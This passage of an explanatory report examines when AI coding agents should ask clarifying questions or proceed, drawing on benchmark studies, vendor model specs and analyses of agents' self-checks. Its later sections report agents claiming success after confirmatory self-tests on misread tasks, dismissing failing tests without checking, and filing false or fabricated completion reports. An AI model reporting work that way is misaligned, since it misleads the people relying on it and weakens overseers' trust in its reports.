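In the bug-report study, some models asked poor questions. Llama asked broad ones, such as "Are there any existing workarounds?", which drew little information. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that the person reporting the bug might well not know. Claude Haiku 3.5 used the same three-question template whatever the problem. But Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first, then asked about four questions about things it couldn't find there, such as the software's intended behavior.

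Agents don't always use the answers they get. When the user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it often searched the code again and found the same files. It solved 52.4 percent of the tasks in which it received file locations and 55.4 percent of those in which it didn't. The two groups contained different tasks, so the answers may not have caused the lower rate, but they don't seem to have helped.

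The rate of asking ranges from zero to nearly every run, depending on the model and the task. Most of these agents don't match their questions to the gaps in their instructions. Making them ask more would help some models and make others worse.

### Instructions and harnesses

The best evidence for why agents rarely ask comes from experiments that keep the model the same and change its surroundings. In one, Pu and colleagues added a sentence or two about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions on MCP-Atlas and measured its average score on checkpoints, the parts of a task that the agent has to get right. Without access to the user, the model scored 39.3 percent.

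| What the prompt said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoint score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | +23.3 |
| Waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | +25.6 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | +23.8 |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | +16.7 |

Telling the agent that the user was very busy cut the number of questions by a third and reduced the benefit by 6.6 points. Telling it that the user was waiting added 80 questions but raised the benefit by only 2.3 points, so most of the extra questions helped little.

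This shows that instructions can make an agent ask less. A system prompt or vendor's guide that tells agents to keep going until they finish could have a similar effect. This is an inference, because the researchers wrote their own prompts and didn't test the ones companies use. The effect also depends on the model, since Qwen 3 Coder asked only when required to, however strongly it was encouraged.

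The harness also affects how often agents ask. In both AM-Bench and the study of vague system-administration tasks, the same models asked more often in some harnesses than in others. It is less certain which features of the harness cause the difference.

### Training that rewards an immediate answer

Companies train chatbots partly on human preferences. Annotators see a conversation and rank several possible next replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this teaches models to guess what a user means rather than ask, because a complete answer looks better to annotators than a question whose benefit comes only later.

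Suppose that k people type the same question, and person i wants the answer yᵢ. If the model gives everyone the answer ŷ, the share of people it satisfies is:

(1/k) Σ 1[ŷ = yᵢ]

Here 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. If the model first asks what each person means and then gives person i the answer ŷᵢ, the share becomes:

(1/k) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Suppose five annotators ask about "football", and three mean the American game while two mean soccer (the numbers are invented). A direct answer about American football satisfies three of them, while asking which game they mean and then answering accordingly satisfies all five. But if the annotators have to rank only the first replies, the three who meant American football will probably prefer the direct answer to a clarifying question. A majority vote will then teach the model to assume that everyone means American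 football.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models with labels that took the next exchange into account. On trivia questions, these models gave better answers than models trained with ordinary labels and were slightly better at judging when to ask. The experiment shows that the way people label replies can affect a model's questions. It doesn't show that ordinary labels are why today's agents rarely ask, and the researchers only "speculate" that they are. Their models answered short factual questions and didn't use tools or work through long tasks.

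### Practice without a user

Agents also learn through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. In coding, automated tests can check whether an attempt succeeded, so no person has to take part. If nobody is there to answer, asking a question uses up a step and yields no information. An agent that guesses right some of the time will do better than one that stops to ask, so training will reinforce guessing.

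That reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training for task completion explains why Qwen 3 Coder seemed to follow a fixed routine on SWE-bench problems, even after the user had given it the information it was looking for. But they compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides their training tasks. To show that training without a user causes agents to ask so rarely, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with a user available to only one of them.

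In the closest experimental result, Liu and colleagues found that training on recorded runs can make models less responsive to the task description. But those models learned by imitation, and the experiment didn't measure how often they asked questions.

Training can also make agents more likely to ask. Anthropic says in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming. It also warns that an agent that stops at every question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

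Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, which Anthropic cites as a sign of the training's effect. But the comparison doesn't include models without the training, which might show the same increase because complex tasks raise more questions. Claude Code's rate of about 3 percent in SWE-chat also comes from models that Anthropic says it trains to ask.

### Benchmarks and unattended work

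Benchmarks may discourage questions because most of them score only the result. SWE-bench Verified excludes bug reports judged underspecified, and its usual test provides no user to answer questions, so an agent that asks one can only lose time. In EgoUseBench, the agent that asked about the candy got no more credit than the three that guessed.

The scoring in these tests gives no credit for asking. This may have made agents ask less often, but that is an inference, and it depends on how developers use the scores. A company that chooses between two versions of a model by their SWE-bench results would have no reason to prefer the one that asks better questions, but none of these studies examines how companies choose.

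Products designed to run without supervision could have a similar effect. If a user starts a job in the evening and goes to bed, an agent that asks a question after five minutes will have done almost nothing by morning. Some users want this kind of independence. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

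Approving an agent's actions is different from answering its questions. A user who has to approve every command can still get infinite scroll instead of page numbers, because each command may look harmless. Users may also turn approvals off but stay at the desk, happy to answer questions. The closest thing to an experiment on unattended work is the prompt about the very busy user. It reduced the number of questions, but that user still replied whenever the agent asked.

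Some products give users other ways to correct a misreading, such as Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the agent shows its whole plan and waits for approval before it starts. In SWE-chat, the tool call that ends the planning stage made up only 0.1 percent of all tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7 percent of the interruptions. Users often stopped the agent just as it was about to turn a plan into code. They may have spotted a wrong assumption that the agent never asked about, or changed their minds after reading the plan.

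## When an agent should ask instead of assuming

A question costs the requester time whether or not it turns out to be needed, so an agent should ask only when the answer is likely to save more than that. Four quantities decide it:

- p is the probability that the agent's favored reading is right.
- L is the cost of completing the wrong task, including the time it takes to notice the mistake and redo the work.
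- c is the cost of a question, including any delay. (In the definition of wrong-goal completion, c stood for the context. From here on it is a cost.)
- r is the chance that the answer settles the matter and the agent acts on it correctly.

An agent that proceeds without asking completes the wrong task with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the requester pays c in every case. With probability r the answer removes the risk, and otherwise the agent falls back on its favored reading. The expected cost of asking is therefore c + (1 − r)(1 − p)L, which is lower than the cost of proceeding when:

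r(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the agent on the meme page is 70 percent sure that the developer wants infinite scroll. The wrong design would waste 60 minutes of the developer's time, a question would take 5, and there is a 90 percent chance that the answer would settle it (all figures are invented). Proceeding without asking would waste an expected 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. Asking would use an expected 5 + 0.1 × 18 = 6.8 minutes, so the agent should ask even though its guess is probably right.

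Proceeding becomes the better choice once p passes 1 − c/(rL), which here is 1 − 5/54, or about 0.91.

This is a special case of what decision theorists call the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form. Let b be the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) the expected value of the best action it could take on those beliefs. A question q has possible answers y, and each would change the beliefs to b_y. The value of the question is:

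VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting c, and acts if no question's value exceeds c. If there are two readings, with a loss of L for the wrong one and none for the right one, this reduces to the rule above. The general form also covers cases with many readings, some of them nearly right.

Asking about an ambiguity has no value if every answer would lead to the same work. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents draw up plans from incomplete records. It measures the value of a hidden fact by the regret that not knowing it can cause, and includes as controls facts that don't change the best plan.

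### Irreversible actions, absent users and repeated questions

If an action is irreversible, L can be much larger. Say the agent is about to delete data that would take someone ten hours to reconstruct. L is then 600 minutes, and with the other figures unchanged, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99 percent sure. An agent that is 95 percent sure should go ahead with the meme page but ask before the deletion.

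Dong and colleagues tested whether an agent that estimates the value of its questions adapts to the stakes. In one task, the agent had to guess an animal from a set of 100 for a reward of 1. In another, based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to pick a diagnosis from 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In a case study where each question carried the same penalty in both tasks, the agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

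The best confidence threshold depends on both L and c. When Dong and colleagues varied the cost of a question on the guessing tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best simple strategy was to ask until 90 percent confident at the two lowest costs, to ask a set number of questions at the middle cost, and to ask nothing at the highest. Their method beat the best simple strategy at the three lower costs but lost at the two highest. At the highest cost, never asking scored 0 and their method scored −0.96, so it was still asking questions that weren't worth their cost. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, which is a problem because a wrong estimate does more harm in diagnosis.

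When the user is away, c rises. Suppose a reply will take eight hours, and each hour of delay is as bad for the requester as losing 5 minutes. That makes c 45 minutes. Asking about the meme page is worth only 0.9 × 0.3 × 60 = 16.2 minutes, so the agent should build its best guess. Asking before the deletion, with the same 70 percent confidence, is worth 162 minutes, so the agent should wait for the answer. While it waits, an agent can still do work that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, both designs for the meme page need a function that fetches the next batch of memes, so the agent can write that first.

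Small questions can each pass the test and still be a nuisance together. Suppose an agent has ten open points and is 90 percent sure of each, with the other figures as before. Each question takes 5 minutes of the user's time and saves an expected 5.4, so asking all ten separately takes 50 minutes to save an expected 54. If the user gets tired of the interruptions and the average rises to 6 minutes per question, asking takes more time than it saves. The saving is also smaller than 54 minutes if a single round of rework would fix several wrong guesses.

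If an agent has to guess on ten independent points and has a 90 percent chance of being right on each, its chance of getting all ten right is only about 35 percent. Listing the ten guesses in one message and inviting corrections disrupts the user much less than ten separate questions, and the user has to respond only to the guesses that are wrong.

### Why an early answer is usually worth more

The later an agent asks a question, the less work the answer can save. If wasted work is the only harm from a mistake, and every step depends on how the agent read the task, a question asked after a fraction t of the job can save only (1 − t)L. In the running example, 16.2 × (1 − t) falls below 5 when t reaches about 0.69. After that, the agent might as well finish and let the user judge the result.

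*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model. It proposes that the value of an answer at time t is at most V(0)(1 − K(t)), where K(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Under this definition, if the agent's first action is based on the wrong goal, K would already equal 1 and an answer would be worthless. The bound makes more sense if K is the share of the whole job already committed.

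The researchers expected missing goals to affect nearly every step from the start, and missing inputs, such as which data source to use, to affect only some steps. To test this, they took 84 LHAW benchmark tasks with information removed and supplied the missing details partway through. The agents couldn't ask for these details, which arrived in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The researchers chose when to send the message based on a percentage of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The table shows, for two of the three sets of tasks, the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

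| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, where tasks take 6 to 20 actions, an early answer about the goal recovered almost all of the performance lost by not knowing it, but an answer 30 percent of the way through a run recovered only about a quarter. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about the goal lose nearly all their value after the first tenth of a run, and that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Their bug-fixing results on SWE-Bench Pro don't support this, because agents that learned the goal 90 percent of the way through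 still succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for agents that never learned it. Some of those bug fixes took a single action, so messages timed for five different points all arrived at the same moment, which makes later answers appear to lose less value than they did.

Each row also covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. On a third set, office tasks, agents failed so often even with full instructions that the timing of goal information made no visible difference. So the results support asking about the goal early, but not a fixed deadline for asking.

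When the researchers let agents ask their own questions on office tasks, the agents started asking late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50 percent.

Some of that delay may be worthwhile, because an agent that looks around first can ask a better question or find that it doesn't need to ask. Suppose a minute of searching the meme site answers the question half the time, for example because every other page has numbered controls. The expected time lost by looking first, then asking if necessary, is 1 + 0.5 × 6.8 = 4.4 minutes, compared with 6.8 for asking at once. If the agent instead finds both designs on the site, it can ask which page the new one should match, which is easier for the developer to answer than "What do you mean by paginate?"

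The agent has to explore without changing anything, so it must check whether the next flight has a window seat before canceling the current one.

### The case for proceeding

An agent has good reason to proceed without asking when the job is small and reversible and any mistake would be easy to see. If it can build a page in two minutes and the developer will see at a glance that the design is wrong, L might be 5 minutes. The question is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.35 minutes, and the agent shouldn't ask. The argument for proceeding is weak for a long research report, even if the agent can write it quickly, because L also includes the reader's time and the harm done if the report competently answers the wrong question and the reader relies on it without noticing. Redoing the work quickly also doesn't recover money the agent has spent or take back an email it has sent.

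Another premise is that users dislike interruptions. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, adds that frequently asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. In the rule, too many questions would then lower r as well as raise c.

This shows that c, the burden a question places on the user, is more than zero, but not that it outweighs the benefit of asking. Hardly anyone has measured this burden for agents. Dong and colleagues assign a fixed penalty to each question and describe modeling the real mental effort as an open research problem. The burden also depends on timing, as Gulati and colleagues note from older research on interruptions. A question that arrives seconds after the request probably disrupts the user less than one that arrives when the user has moved on to something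 else. A wrong result also interrupts the user, but later.

One premise is that a draft reveals what people want better than a question does. A developer who has never thought about page controls may be unable to answer a question about them, but may know within seconds of scrolling that the page feels wrong. For requesters who work out what they want by seeing results, r is low for a question and high for a draft.

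A draft shows only one reading of the task. A user who sees a polished infinite scroll may accept it without learning that numbered pages were possible, whereas asking would have presented both options. The argument for drafting first also applies only to things that can be drafts, which excludes a booking. A full build can be a draft, but it takes unnecessary work if a rough sketch would have prompted the same reaction.

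### The case for asking

The case for asking depends on the agent having a reasonable estimate of p, the probability that its reading is correct. An agent that hasn't noticed a second reading in effect sets p to 1 and will never ask under the rule, so the rule can help only with gaps the agent has noticed.

Overestimating p does more damage than underestimating it. If the true value is 0.7 but the agent believes it is 0.95, it proceeds and loses an expected 18 minutes, when asking would have lost 6.8, so the error wastes 11.2 minutes. If the true value is 0.95 but the agent believes it is 0.7, it asks and loses an expected 5.3 minutes instead of 3, so the error wastes 2.3. An unnecessary question wastes at most c, while failing to ask a necessary one can waste almost all of L. An agent that doesn't trust its estimate of p therefore has some reason to lean toward asking when a mistake would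 waste a lot of time. This would be a bad policy for minor details, because the unnecessary questions would add up.

An agent that asks a question also assumes that the user knows the answer. Someone ordering a report on a colleague's behalf may not know what the colleague needs. In the running example, a question is worth asking as long as r is above 5/18, or about 0.28, so the user doesn't have to be reliable. But that threshold is correct only if an unhelpful answer does no harm. If the user picks an option at random to get the agent moving again, the agent may become more confident in a wrong reading.

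Finally, the agent has to ask a useful question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that models that aren't rewarded for reducing uncertainty tend to ask generic, safe questions that yield little information. A question like "Can you tell me more about what you need?" leaves the user to guess what is unclear.

Specific questions don't guarantee success, though. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions such as "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked broader questions about format. Yet Claude succeeded in 11 percent of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent. Gulati and colleagues suggest that question quality may matter more than frequency, but this is hard to reconcile with their description of the questions. They acknowledge that other differences between the models could explain the result.

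### Options between asking and assuming

The table compares asking, guessing silently, and some alternatives in the running example. The figures are invented, and different figures would change the ranking.

| Option | What it costs and achieves | Expected cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed silently | Right 70 percent of the time | 18.0 |
| Ask at once | 5 minutes, settles it 90 percent of the time | 6.8 |
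| Inspect the evidence, then ask if needed | 1 minute, settles it half the time | 4.4 |
| State an assumption and continue | 1 minute to read, catches half of wrong guesses before they cost anything | 10.0 |
| Show a small sample | 7 minutes, settles it 95 percent of the time | 7.9 |
| Deliver both versions | 10 minutes to compare them | 10.0 |

When the answer might be in the files, inspecting them is usually the best option, but they won't reveal a preference the user hasn't recorded.

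Stating an assumption takes little effort, but it saves time only if the user reads it early. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* for developers includes a self-check for high-risk cases, in which the model looks for unstated assumptions and makes them explicit. A check on text already written can help a reader spot a wrong guess, but only after the work is done. It is better for an agent to state an assumption just before the first step that depends on it.

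In the table, showing a sample is slightly worse than asking a question, but only because the developer can probably answer the question. If r for the question were 0.5, asking would take 14 minutes and the sample would still take 7.9. For a long report, the sample could be an outline or one finished section. For a change to 10,000 records, it could be the first five, provided the agent works on a copy.

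An agent can deliver two versions without waiting for a reply, which is useful when the user is asleep. This doesn't suit purchases, as with the two candies, and it doesn't help if the user wanted a third thing. It also gives the user more to review. Four open points with two options each would produce 16 versions, more than a user would want to compare.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

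OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models taking more consequential actions have to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. OpenAI now organizes the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

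Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. This is the stated assumption from the table, applied where a wrong guess is easy to undo.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that under the new edition, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the readings if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. In one example, a user asks for chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby for under $20, and the model can see an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. In the approved response, the model finds a restaurant, then asks whether to add a note about the allergy before it orders.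 Ordering without mentioning the allergy is a bad response. Adding the note without asking is also bad, because the user never told the model about the allergy. The approved response fits the rule because searching for a restaurant is harmless under either reading, and the model asks just before the step that could hurt someone.

The 2025 edition was more explicit about the trade-off. When a user's intent was unclear, it told the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess if it could, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". It told agents to lean toward caution, "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". It also told models to avoid trivial questions and to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want. Those instructions correspond to a large L and a high p, although OpenAI gave no numbers.

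Its examples show how an agent can combine several questions or make a wrong guess less harmful. When asked to book a business trip to London, the model lists what it plans to do, including a $4,000 budget limit and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections once, before booking. When asked to clean up an inbox, it offers to archive old promotions instead of deleting them, so that a wrong guess is easy to undo.

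OpenAI expects its agents to fill in missing details themselves instead of asking about everything, while controlling side effects and weighing reversibility against finishing quickly (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2026 edition of the Model Spec lowered the rule on side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. A user in a hurry could presumably tell the agent to skip its usual precautions.

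OpenAI also no longer lists misunderstanding the task separately from execution errors. The 2025 edition did, with the example of a model that deletes every file when the user says "clean up my desktop". The new edition has a single category for failures that originate with the model. thezvi would have kept the two separate, and the rule supports this, because asking a question can prevent a misunderstanding but not an execution error.

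Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (2026) "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An approach based on character presumably leaves the model more room to judge when to ask. Anthropic's practical guidance on agents favors pausing over assuming, but not at every question, which is consistent with the rule.

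Both companies caution that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Neither has published figures for how much a question burdens a user or how confident a model should be before it proceeds, so a developer who wants to apply the rule has to estimate c and L for their own users and tasks.

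## Self-checks and completion reports on wrong-goal work

An agent that neither asks a question nor states an assumption can still test its work before handing it over. On the meme page, it could scroll to the bottom and check that the number of memes grows from 20 to 40. This test would pass even if the developer had wanted numbered pages.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between establishing that a program satisfies a specification and establishing that the specification captures what the requester asked for. A coding agent has to do both. The scrolling test addresses only the first, and even a mathematical proof that the page always loads 20 more memes wouldn't establish the second.

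### The shared-reading argument

The argument that a self-check can't expose a misreading has three premises:

1. The agent builds the work to satisfy the reading it has adopted, ĝ.
2. It derives the check, including the expected result, from the same reading.
3. No other information about the intended goal, g*, affects whether the check passes.

If all three hold, the check passes equally often whether the reading is right or wrong. Let T stand for a passing check. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent chose the right reading, once the check has passed, are:

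P(ĝ = g* | T) / P(ĝ ≠ g* | T) = [P(ĝ = g*) / P(ĝ ≠ g*)] × [P(T | ĝ = g*) / P(T | ĝ ≠ g*)]

The last fraction equals 1, so the odds don't change. If there was a 70 percent chance before the test that the agent had picked the right design, the chance is still 70 percent afterwards, and a hundred more tests of the same kind wouldn't change it. The tests are still useful for finding bugs, but they show only that the work satisfies ĝ, which is true of every wrong-goal completion.

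*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to simulate how structures deform. Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation in both its code and its tests' expected results. The code passed those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks. The study found a shared assumption or error of this kind in 71 (28.5 percent) of 249 failed submissions by six models.

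Simpler faults were more common. In 73.1 percent of the failed submissions, the agent's tests covered too few cases, and in 70.3 percent the agent relied on general properties that many wrong programs also have. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver then failed on a distorted shape. A submission could have several faults. Language models labeled the faults and often disagreed, and a final model then decided. Even so, a shared reading doesn't seem to be the main reason self-checks miss errors in this kind of work.

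*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) similarly reports that in 75.3 percent of failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a substitute for it. For example, an internal merge routine might pass the agent's test while the live service still uses the old code. An agent can make this mistake even when it has understood the request correctly.

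Adding tests helps only if they don't all depend on the same misreading. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to grade other agents' solutions, and some of these programs imposed conditions that the task didn't justify. The study examined 16 of those programs and found that eight had been tested only on solutions that already met the unjustified condition, which the paper calls "confirmatory self-testing".

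### When a check can expose a misreading

The first premise usually holds. An agent may build something other than what it planned, but a self-check can catch that mistake without revealing anything about the goal. The other two premises fail more often because a project may contain information about the goal that didn't come from the agent.

The second premise fails when someone else wrote the test. Suppose the meme site already has a test that clicks "next" on every page with a list. Infinite scroll would fail that test, giving the agent a reason to reconsider. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, supplies public checks so that agents can confirm their reading of the instruction. Most existing tests predate the request, though, and may not cover the point in doubt.

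A test can also be too coarse, even when it comes from the right people. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The bug concerned flush, a command that makes a program send its waiting output immediately. An agent using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B made the program flush after every write, but the command itself still had no effect. The change passed the project's test, which writes some text, calls flush, writes again and then checks only that a flush happened at some point. The change also caused errors with outputs that don't support flushing. This is a single bug, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

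An agent can also go back to the documents. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to use new data to repair some fields of a record while preserving the valid ones. The agent first considered a design that did this, then settled on one that could overwrite valid fields, and failed two of 69 tests. When it had to report that choice and reconsider it before writing code, it passed all 69. The paper argues that an agent can accept a mistake again if it reviews its work using the same reasoning that led to the mistake, so it has to compare the work with the source material without relying on that reasoning.

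An agent can catch a misreading by rereading the source if the source makes clear what is wanted. If a specification reads "numbered pages, 20 items each" and the agent overlooked it, a second look could reveal the error. Rereading "Could we paginate?" would not show the agent which of its two readings was meant.

A second agent can write the tests instead. In the finite element study, a tester worked from the task specification and couldn't see the coder's source code or conversation. With GPT-6 Astra as the coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, 6 of 85 submissions failed. Astra alone failed in 15 of 85 trials, but it had only one attempt at each and couldn't run its code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a separate tester. A tester that receives the same ambiguous sentence as the coder may interpret it the same way.

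The third premise fails when data from outside the agent's interpretation of the task affect the result. For example, an agent that stores prices as decimals in a database that records cents could compare its order totals with last month's invoices and find them off by a factor of 100. Similarly, Kimball's engineer discovered he was using the wrong statistical method when one of his figures fell far outside a printed table.

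Real use can also expose problems that an agent's own tests miss. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote their own version of Make, a tool that builds programs from source code. It passed every test the agents had written, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software revealed missing and incomplete features that took about another week to implement and debug.

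A conflict with outside information doesn't prove that the agent is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the benchmark's reference answer, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined.

So the argument holds completely only when no information about the goal exists outside the requester's head. If a file, a test or the data contains such information, a self-check can expose the misreading, provided the agent uses the information and takes any conflict with its reading of the task seriously.

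### Turing's analysis of failed runs

*Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) reports a large analysis of confident failures by Turing, a company that builds training and evaluation data for AI models. It covers 3,600 trials of a benchmark in which agents work on a command line, with ten combinations of model, harness and settings each attempting 45 tasks eight times. After setting aside faults in the harness or the grading program, Turing attributed 2,980 failures to the agents.

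It classified each failure by what went wrong and separately recorded what the agent claimed about its work. The last column of the table gives the share of failures in which the agent ran its own checks, concluded that they passed and declared success.

| What went wrong | Share of failures (%) | Failures | Tasks | Claimed success after passing its own checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the problem | 38.4 | 1,143 | 18 | 65 |
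| Left out a stated requirement | 28.8 | 857 | 13 | 60 |
| Missed a numerical target | 22.1 | 659 | 10 | 77 |
| Broke under repeated or overlapping operations | 9.0 | 267 | 4 | 67 |
| Failed to deliver a usable result | 1.8 | 54 | 17 | 0 |

Overall, 65.4 percent of the failures ended in what Turing calls confident false completion. Nearly all the failed runs (98.2 percent) produced a usable result with the wrong content.

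In 528 of the 1,143 misreadings, the agent applied a correct calculation to the wrong records. In a clinical task, the agent applied the right rule for adverse events that arise during treatment, but to a different population from the one in the study protocol. It marked a record "Y" that should have been "N", checked the output against its own reading of the task and reported success. In another 395 misreadings, the agent confused two sets of identifiers and so attached items to the wrong owner. In the other 220, it turned a rule written in ordinary prose into the wrong formula.

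These look more like misreadings of the task's rules than silent choices about an ambiguous request. In the clinical task, the agent could have found its mistake by rereading the protocol.

Agents were even more confident when they missed a numerical target, and a shared misreading doesn't explain those cases well. In a forecasting task, the agent accurately reported "2,400 rows, no nulls, sensible levels" but never computed the forecast's error, even though the task set a limit on it. In another task, an agent reported that 100 runs had produced identical output, but it had assigned the work the same way each time, and the output changed when the assignment did.

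The 38.4 percent figure is weak evidence of how often agents misread tasks in general. Turing chose the hardest tasks in its own set, though they are about as hard as the official Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 33.9 percent of them, compared with 34.4 percent on the official leaderboard. More importantly, Turing determined what went wrong partly from the trap that reviewers had already identified in each task. Excluding failures to deliver, the task counts in the table add up to exactly 45, so each task seems to belong to a single category. The misreading category has 18 of the 45 tasks, or 40 percent, which is close to its 38.4 percent share of failures, and the other categories match just as closely. The percentages therefore largely reflect the mix of tasks that Turing selected.

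Turing also classified the failures itself and gives no figures for agreement with independent annotators. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since it uses the post to present failures like these as a guide to the data it builds and to invite readers to request samples. Scale Labs similarly describes agents on the benchmark giving answers that "look plausible and well-structured but rest on the wrong assumptions", but it offers examples rather than a count.

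### What a claim of success is worth

Turing's comparison of passing and failing trials depends less on how it sorted the failures. Agents ran a check about equally often in both groups but claimed success slightly more often in the failing trials.

If the odds that an agent has succeeded are 2 to 1 (a 66.7 percent probability) and it then asserts success, the odds become 2 × (80.6 / 84.3), or about 1.91 to 1 (65.7 percent). The table gives the same calculation for each sign.

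| Sign | Passing trials (%) | Failing trials (%) | Chance of success after seeing it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ran a check | 76.4 | 76.8 | 66.6 |
| Agent asserted success | 80.6 | 84.3 | 65.7 |
| Agent hedged or mentioned a gap | 7.1 | 3.7 | 79.3 |

An agent's claim of success should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it succeeded. The drop of one percentage point is no reason to distrust an agent for making the claim, since at most 620 trials passed, all from the same 45 tasks, and the difference could easily be chance. Hedging had a larger effect, but that result is based on at most 44 passing trials.

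The starting odds are also invented, and they are much better than Turing's agents achieved, since at most 17 percent of the trials passed. The percentages pool ten configurations, the best of which succeeded 4.7 times as often as the worst. A claim of success could be more informative within a single configuration than it is in the pooled data.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a passing self-test was slightly more informative. Ten agents worked on 73 programming tasks in which each stage extended a feature the agent had built earlier. When an agent's last self-test passed, the new behavior passed the hidden tests 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent across all stages. By the calculation above, a passing self-test would raise a 66.7 percent chance of success to about 68.7 percent.

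Stages often failed even when the agent's checks covered all the acceptance criteria. They passed 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent when the checks covered only some. Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages that failed without any error from the previous stage, even though the agent's checks had covered every criterion and passed. Faulty logic or a misread specification caused 54.4 percent of these failures. In a sample of 60 such stages, the agents had the information they needed to write a better test. The first expectation that the code failed to meet was explicit in a specification in 34 stages, followed from the specifications in 12 and followed from the existing code in 14.

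Agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. Of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent called the failure unrelated or older than its changes in 321 (87.5 percent). In only 23 of those 321 had it run the same test on the starting code to confirm this. Some of these explanations were probably correct, since 45.2 percent of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

If the tests agents write revealed much, we would expect agents to do noticeably worse without them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed the prompts for four models to encourage or discourage new test files. GPT-5.2 solved 359 of 500 problems whether or not the prompt told it to write tests. When discouraged from writing tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer problems and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer,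 but neither difference was statistically significant. The results don't rule out a moderate benefit, and all the agents could still run the project's existing tests, which reflect what its developers intended.

### True, false and fabricated reports

A completion report can mislead by accurately describing the wrong work, making a false claim about what the agent did, or citing invented evidence. The table shows what each could look like on the meme page.

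| Kind of report | Example | How someone could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| True account of work on the wrong goal | "I added infinite scroll," and it works | Find out which design the developer wanted |
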